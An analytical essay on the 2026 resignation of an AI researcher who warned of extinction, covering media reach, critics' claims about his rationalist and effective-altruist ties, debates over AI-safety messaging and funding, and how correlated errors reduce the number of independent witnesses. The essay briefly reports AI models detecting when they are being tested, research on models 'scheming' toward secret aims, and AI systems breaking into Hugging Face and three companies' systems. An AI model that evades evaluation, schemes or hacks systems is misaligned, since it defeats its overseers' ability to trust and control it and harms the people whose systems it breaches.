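People who leave AI companies can describe what they saw there, and they sometimes give up money to do it. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt". The post had more than 115 million views by the following evening.

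Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. So he could say he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His sacrifice was real but partial, because he had worked there for only four months and kept his shares in OpenAI. Colleagues backed him up, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days.

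Better-known people had said much the same to far fewer readers. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about one million. A July 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development also drew less attention, though more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, arguing that Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026, so by September many were receptive to harsh criticism of AI companies.

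He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A small accident can start a cascade, which can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Under either explanation, Coxon's reach is weak evidence of his merits as a messenger, and the number of views doesn't measure how many people believed him.

Reports about Coxon's past soon followed, including one in the Wall Street Journal on his rationalist ties. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, went further and called the resignation part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and has little patience with people who want to stop it, gave three pieces of evidence. In 2021 Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political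 technology" that had reportedly taken EA grants. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, although Goertzel admits the exact figure is "online gossip". 80,000 Hours, an EA careers service, had long advised people to join AI labs and change them from within.

All this makes it likely that Coxon knew the arguments about extinction before he worked on large models. It doesn't show that anyone planned his resignation, and Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt". Pirate Wires, a technology publication, later reported, citing anonymous sources, that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI-safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source said the firm had also booked Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with the resignation. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, reposted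 the claim on the conservative forum Free Republic. Coxon had earlier insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. If the sources are right, that denial is more damaging than the bookings, because anyone whose post reaches 100 million people could use a publicist.

The ties weaken one inference that readers may have drawn. If a programmer with no views on AI is frightened by something he sees at work, his fear is some evidence that the thing is frightening, but it is much weaker evidence if he was already afraid when he arrived. What he saw, though, doesn't depend on when he became afraid. Coxon told Mills that models can now detect when researchers are testing them, and other researchers can check that.

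Another critic, Ian Duncan (2026), used the resignation to introduce a long and hostile history of the rationalists in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. Two days later, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026) presented the essay to Chinese readers in translation. According to Huxiu's summary, the warning may well be sincere, but the people who assess AI and the people they assess belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, with no rules on conflicts of interest. Both critics questioned Coxon's independence rather than the sincerity of his fears, and he could have addressed this by describing his background in the first post.

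No published poll seems to have measured trust in Coxon before and after these reports. The reports came too late to limit the post's reach, but they could still affect how people respond to what he says next.

### Objections to a popular movement

Some people who take AI risk seriously don't want a mass movement, whoever speaks for it. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 that a popular movement needs simple, fixed demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would by then have been stuck with an unworkable demand. He also warned that members would drift towards related causes with more appeal, such as hostility to big technology companies, and that politicians could satisfy them with laws that do nothing about extinction.

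McCoy called this view "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" found in AI safety. McCoy said that Congress will pass laws on AI in any case, and that the groups that organise will shape them. That is a good reason to take part, but it doesn't show that the laws would address extinction. Transformer adds that the public ranks extinction so low among its worries that it may need a coalition to get into a bill at all.

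The two positions are closer than they sound. Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, and his model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Young people, artists and trade unionists are mainstream messengers too. He objects to recruiting them into a single AI safety movement, partly because officials who discovered its donors would dismiss even genuine public concern as "astroturf", or fake grassroots support.

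McCoy's own employer, Humans First, has since faced that charge. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article, alleges that effective altruists set up the group and recruited conservatives to front it. Even if effective altruists did found it, its conservative supporters may mean what they say. Bannon, for example, had already fought the ban on state AI laws in 2025.

Leicht also expects the public to judge every AI-safety organisation by the movement's worst moments. Research on protest partly supports him. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, told Transformer that Insulate Britain's unpopular roadblocks had drawn attention to home insulation and helped moderate groups win policy changes. But she said violence can bring down a whole movement. Leicht interprets the research as showing that moderates benefit only when people see them as clearly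 separate from the radicals.

The Center for AI Safety struggled to maintain that separation when it hired Sherman as director of public engagement. Podcast clips then surfaced of him saying people should respond to the AI race by marching on the companies' labs and setting fire to them. The centre parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him and said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

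He had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, but he was not a Berkeley insider. He had known nothing about AI until a couple of years before his interview with Transformer, and he joked that editing video was as technical as he got. He was the sort of regular person he recommends, but his employer still had to disown what he said.

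## Should the community tone down, disclose or defend its culture?

Even with new messengers, MIRI will keep publishing books, Lightcone will keep hosting conferences, and reporters will keep writing about both, so the people involved have to decide how much of their way of life to show. Some want to look and sound more ordinary, while others would rather say exactly what they believe and put up with the ridicule. Many critics instead want to know who pays whom and who is close to whom.

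### Weirdness points

The best-known argument for toning down is Peter Wildeford's *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014). He wrote that people take odd opinions less seriously, and that one odd trait makes everything else about a person seem odd. Someone who asks friends to give half their income to MIRI, go vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen at death and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance. Wildeford guessed that this person would do better to choose just one of these. He also advised dressing conventionally and backing ordinary policies that are almost as good as the radical ones. He admitted that his evidence wasn't very strong, though Bashir's experiments on activists give the advice some support.

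*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) applies the same reasoning to opinions. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, testifies before Congress, and then tweets about zoning reform. Listeners will wonder how serious the threat is if she has attention left over for zoning. AI-safety advocates also share a reputation, so when one of them voices views on immigration or the Middle East, they all lose some credibility with people who don't yet agree with them. The essay recommends that safety groups take no position on other issues, that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that advocates look for champions on both the left and the right.

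The essay's cautionary example is climate change, where activists took up so many other causes that sceptical Republicans thought they were being asked to accept them all together. But according to the essay, fossil-fuel companies also spent decades and billions making climate a left-wing issue, because carbon taxes threatened their profits. Activists might therefore have made little difference by keeping quiet about other causes, and AI companies have a similar reason to resist regulation. The advice is still easy to follow, since advocates give up very little by not tweeting about unrelated issues such as zoning.

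It is less clear whether oddness works like a budget. In *The economy of weirdness*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2015) pointed out that many odd traits are divisive. A trait that 90% of people dislike and 10% like can help someone who needs a few people to be very keen, such as an author or the founder of an experimental research group. It hurts someone who needs nearly everybody to think them basically all right. Grace also noted that an organisation's interests can differ from those of its members. You might do best advocating for "whales and bad haircuts", while your whale charity would much prefer you to stick to whales.

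That may explain a lot about the rationalists' position. For years they mainly needed a few committed researchers and donors, and a reputation for strange ideas probably helped attract them. A bill needs a majority of legislators, most of whom only have to find its supporters acceptable. The same style that worked for recruiting in 2010 could therefore lose votes in 2026.

One reader of Wildeford's post objected that "weird" combines several different judgments. A punk-rock vegan may seem unserious, a person with five radical beliefs may seem untrustworthy, and someone who demands a universal basic income may seem unrealistic. Wearing a suit helps only with the first of these, and it would not reassure people who worry about FTX's money or conflicts of interest.

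Toning down is also much harder on some people than on others. Another reader, who had always seemed odd for reasons largely outside their control, said they had come to feel that every odd thing they did was making the world worse. Wildeford had changed his mind by 2022. He argued for "keeping EA weird" because effective altruism's oddness had brought neglected subjects such as AI risk to people's attention, and he thought the movement now had enough credibility to stay odd. FTX collapsed the same year, and that credibility must have looked much less secure afterwards.

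Advocates can also soften the warning itself. Some effective altruists suggest starting with milder failures, in which an AI does what you asked in a way you didn't want, and mentioning extinction later or not at all. But milder failures can be solved without drastic measures. If a recommendation system makes people angry, the company can go back to showing posts in date order, so a listener persuaded by that example has no reason to support an international treaty. Engagious's July tests suggest that this may not matter to an advocate who only wants one modest law.

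### The case for plain speech

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argued against softening warnings about AI. He wrote that listeners are good at noticing embarrassment, and that they will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker acts as though it is. He once urged the guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out in a process that could start within three years.

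His other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill thought a slightly milder version might have become law, but Soares thought it was already too mild. Politicians such as Ted Cruz were describing AI rules as a handicap in the race with China, and Soares argued that the request seemed "fishy" because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual paperwork. He conceded that he and his friend had each interpreted the outcome to fit what they already believed. Cruz's alarm at Coxon's blunt post in 2026 fits Soares's view, but much else had happened by then, including the attack on Hugging Face.

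Soares's best evidence is the response to his and Yudkowsky's book. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had been willing to do so in public. Blunt claims evidently didn't offend them, but they still saw a downside to being associated with the book, which is what people who favour toning down the culture worry about.

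Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger you actually believe in, and he says you can do it politely. In the comments on his essay, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed but warned them against treating disputed claims as obvious. He argued that listeners who don't find a claim obvious will wonder whether you think they're idiots, and may not feel free to ask why you believe it. Soares accepted most of this.

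His argument doesn't depend on group houses. An advocate can wear a suit, say nothing about her household and still tell a senator that AI may kill everyone. So advocates can follow much of the advice to tone down the culture and still speak plainly. The disagreement is about whether to soften the claim.

Another argument for the culture is that people who don't mind seeming odd may be readier to give an unpopular warning early. Yudkowsky, for example, founded his institute more than two decades before ChatGPT. Duncan (2026) answers in *Who Owns the Machines?* that the "crackpots didn't get more persuasive"; the technology improved and made them look prescient. He adds that foreseeing that a technology will be powerful is different from foreseeing what it will do. In 1995, many people correctly expected the internet to be enormous, but some of them also wrongly expected it to bring a golden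 age of democratic debate.

Duncan is right that the two forecasts should be judged separately. The rationalists deserve credit for the first, which most academics ignored, but nobody can yet judge the second. Tolerating strange ideas lets in false alarms, such as the fear of demons among Leverage's researchers, as well as true ones. To judge how well the culture gives early warning, someone would have to count both, and no one seems to have tried.

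### Do effective altruists manage impressions?

In spring 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, accused many effective altruists of managing impressions when they should report what they think. He meant Anthropic's leaders and some people around Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Scott Alexander, one of the community's most widely read bloggers, disagreed. He pointed out that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He also defended careful phrasing, saying he often met people who had been put off by MIRI's writing but came to take AI risk seriously because of his.

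Bensinger apologised for the wording of his first post, which he called sloppy, but stood by its main charge. He replied that nobody outside the field knows what "really, really badly" means, and that Amodei had given the number only because an interviewer asked for it. He wanted people to judge Anthropic by the average of its statements, weighting each one by how visible the company tries to make it. He thought that by this standard Anthropic sounded like an ordinary firm that takes safety seriously, even though its leaders believed something far more alarming.

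This is a good test because it would catch a company that says frightening things only where few people will see them. Neither man ran it, which would require collecting a company's statements and having strangers rate them. Amodei has since made at least one statement that would score well. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), he published an essay in September 2026 in which he called, in bold type, for companies to improve their models more slowly. Alexander's readers and Soares's dinner guests are only anecdotal evidence on whether blunt or careful writing persuades more people.

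### Cautious funders and the EA name

Reputation also affects who gets money, according to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), he said that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund with money from Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Habryka said a project had to be both good and obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the foundation to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode one-sided, and Habryka has a stake in the matter, since he says Lightcone can no longer get this money.

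Moskovitz has answered that everyone else describes the issue as reputation, while he cares about his own responsibility. He would welcome other donors, and says he seems powerful only because grantees have nowhere else to go. His position is reasonable, because nobody has to fund work he is unwilling to defend. But his answer also supports much of Habryka's point, because when a field depends this heavily on one donor, that donor's discomfort can decide who speaks for it.

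Many people who came to AI safety through EA have stopped using the name, but Arden Koehler, who directs the website of 80,000 Hours, thinks her organisation should keep talking about EA openly. She argues that nobody yet knows which efforts will make advanced AI go well, so the field needs people who keep asking what would do the most good and who can change course. She expects money, politics and hype to distract them from that question, and thinks a community with explicit moral aims helps them resist. Koehler grants that a different movement might do this better but doubts that building one is practical. Her argument is about doing the work well, so it would hold even if the EA name put some listeners off.

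Another drawback of dropping the name is that reporters can discover the connection. An organisation that takes EA money and hires from EA groups but presents itself as unconnected gives them a better story than the connection alone would have. Humans First and Coxon have both had coverage of this kind.

Leaving something out isn't always concealment, though. A speaker giving a talk about AI hides nothing that matters by not mentioning how many partners he has. But the audience would benefit from knowing who pays him and whether he is close to the people whose work he is judging.

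### How independent are the witnesses?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a fallacy. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Even if he is right about its origin, the story could be true, and only evidence about AI can settle whether it is.

Duncan avoids this mistake by separating two claims. The first is that AI is very likely to kill everyone. He thinks this is wrong or wildly overconfident, because the probabilities people quote have no base rate behind them and are "vibes with a percent sign". The second is that the people giving the warning should be trusted to keep AI safe. He says that looking into their record is therefore a reference check, as it would be for anyone who wanted a position of trust. He cites the Center for Applied Rationality, which admitted that it had lent legitimacy to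 a man facing credible allegations of abuse and had failed to respond adequately. It is fair to hold this against an organisation that wants the public's trust.

A further question is how much it should impress us that many people give the same warning. Suppose that n people each estimate the danger, that their errors have the same variance, σ², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r. If the errors were independent, the average of all the estimates would have an error variance of σ²/n. With correlation, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives the number of independent witnesses that the group is worth:

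m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Forty people count as about eight independent witnesses if r is 0.1, and about two if r is 0.5. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the group can never count as more than 1/r independent witnesses. If r is 0.5, eighty people still count as about two.

Nobody has measured r for AI-safety researchers, and how often they agree wouldn't measure it, because people can agree without making any error if they have all seen the same true thing. But there are reasons to think r is well above zero. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. A small circle of EA-aligned donors pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. METR, which evaluates the leading companies' models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder used to work at OpenAI,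 now heads safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient.

Transformer found that people generally handle these ties in good faith. Honest people can still share a mistake, and Transformer quotes a paper by researchers who fear this is happening in the study of "scheming", where an AI secretly pursues its own aims. Most papers on scheming come from a small group of people who often write together and who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics compare this group to the scientists who, fifty years ago, read too much into the signs apes made. The critics want better experiments because they take scheming seriously.

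In *EA Safety*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) describes another source of shared error. Rao has had friends among the rationalists for nearly 20 years and thinks their network has grown powerful enough to need checks. In Rao's account, its members are practised at handling uncertainty within a model but much less comfortable with the thought that the model itself may be wrong. If so, an argument between a member who says 60% and one who says 80% can look like independent checking when both numbers depend on the same assumptions.

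Duncan's own arithmetic is less convincing. He assumes a Bay Area engineer works with about 150 people at each job and has about 600 colleagues over a decade, each of whom has 600 more. That makes 360,000 people, roughly the region's whole engineering workforce, and he concludes that independent oversight from this pool is "independent in name only". As he admits, this calculation leaves out the overlap between groups of colleagues. His reasoning would also disqualify every engineer in the region from checking any other, rationalist or not. He makes a stronger point when he asks who is checking whom if a lab's safety researcher is sleeping with someone at the "independent" evaluator.

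### Evidence from outside the circle

Some people who warn about AI risk made their careers outside the rationalist community. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying he would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. The gap between his figures supports Duncan's complaint that these numbers aren't measurements. But the danger is serious on either figure, and Hinton reached that view without being part of the community's culture.

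Other evidence doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Millar lists other safety breaches that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September 2026, and Google's announcement two days later that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. These reports are more believable than a boast because admitting to break-ins invites lawsuits and regulation, even though companies may like their products to seem powerful. They show that developers can lose control of present systems, but they don't settle whether future systems could kill everyone.

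People who play down the danger have interests as well. Elon Musk, who is building his own lab, called the Coxon affair a psy-op, as Duncan notes, and within the same two weeks he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If companies filter their research this way, reassuring papers from their staff also deserve less weight. The community's critics deserve less weight too when they rely on one another, as Greenwood did on Gyges.

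Disclosure risks showing opponents what to attack. Transformer took that risk when it disclosed its own funding from Coefficient in its article on insularity, and this made its criticism more credible. Disclosure also doesn't have to expose anyone's private life. An evaluator can require staff to tell it about their relationships and stand aside from any work those relationships affect, and it can publish the rule without naming anyone. Relationships within a field are so common among academics that the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place has a name, the "two-body problem". Habryka says that METR and the Alignment Research Center have already mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest.

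Disclosure only lets an audience know how much to discount what the group says. To reduce that discount, funders would have to pay people outside the group to check its claims. The forty researchers are worth about two independent witnesses. Forty more like them would add almost nothing, but five equally reliable outsiders would raise the total to about seven if their errors were independent of the group's and of one another's.
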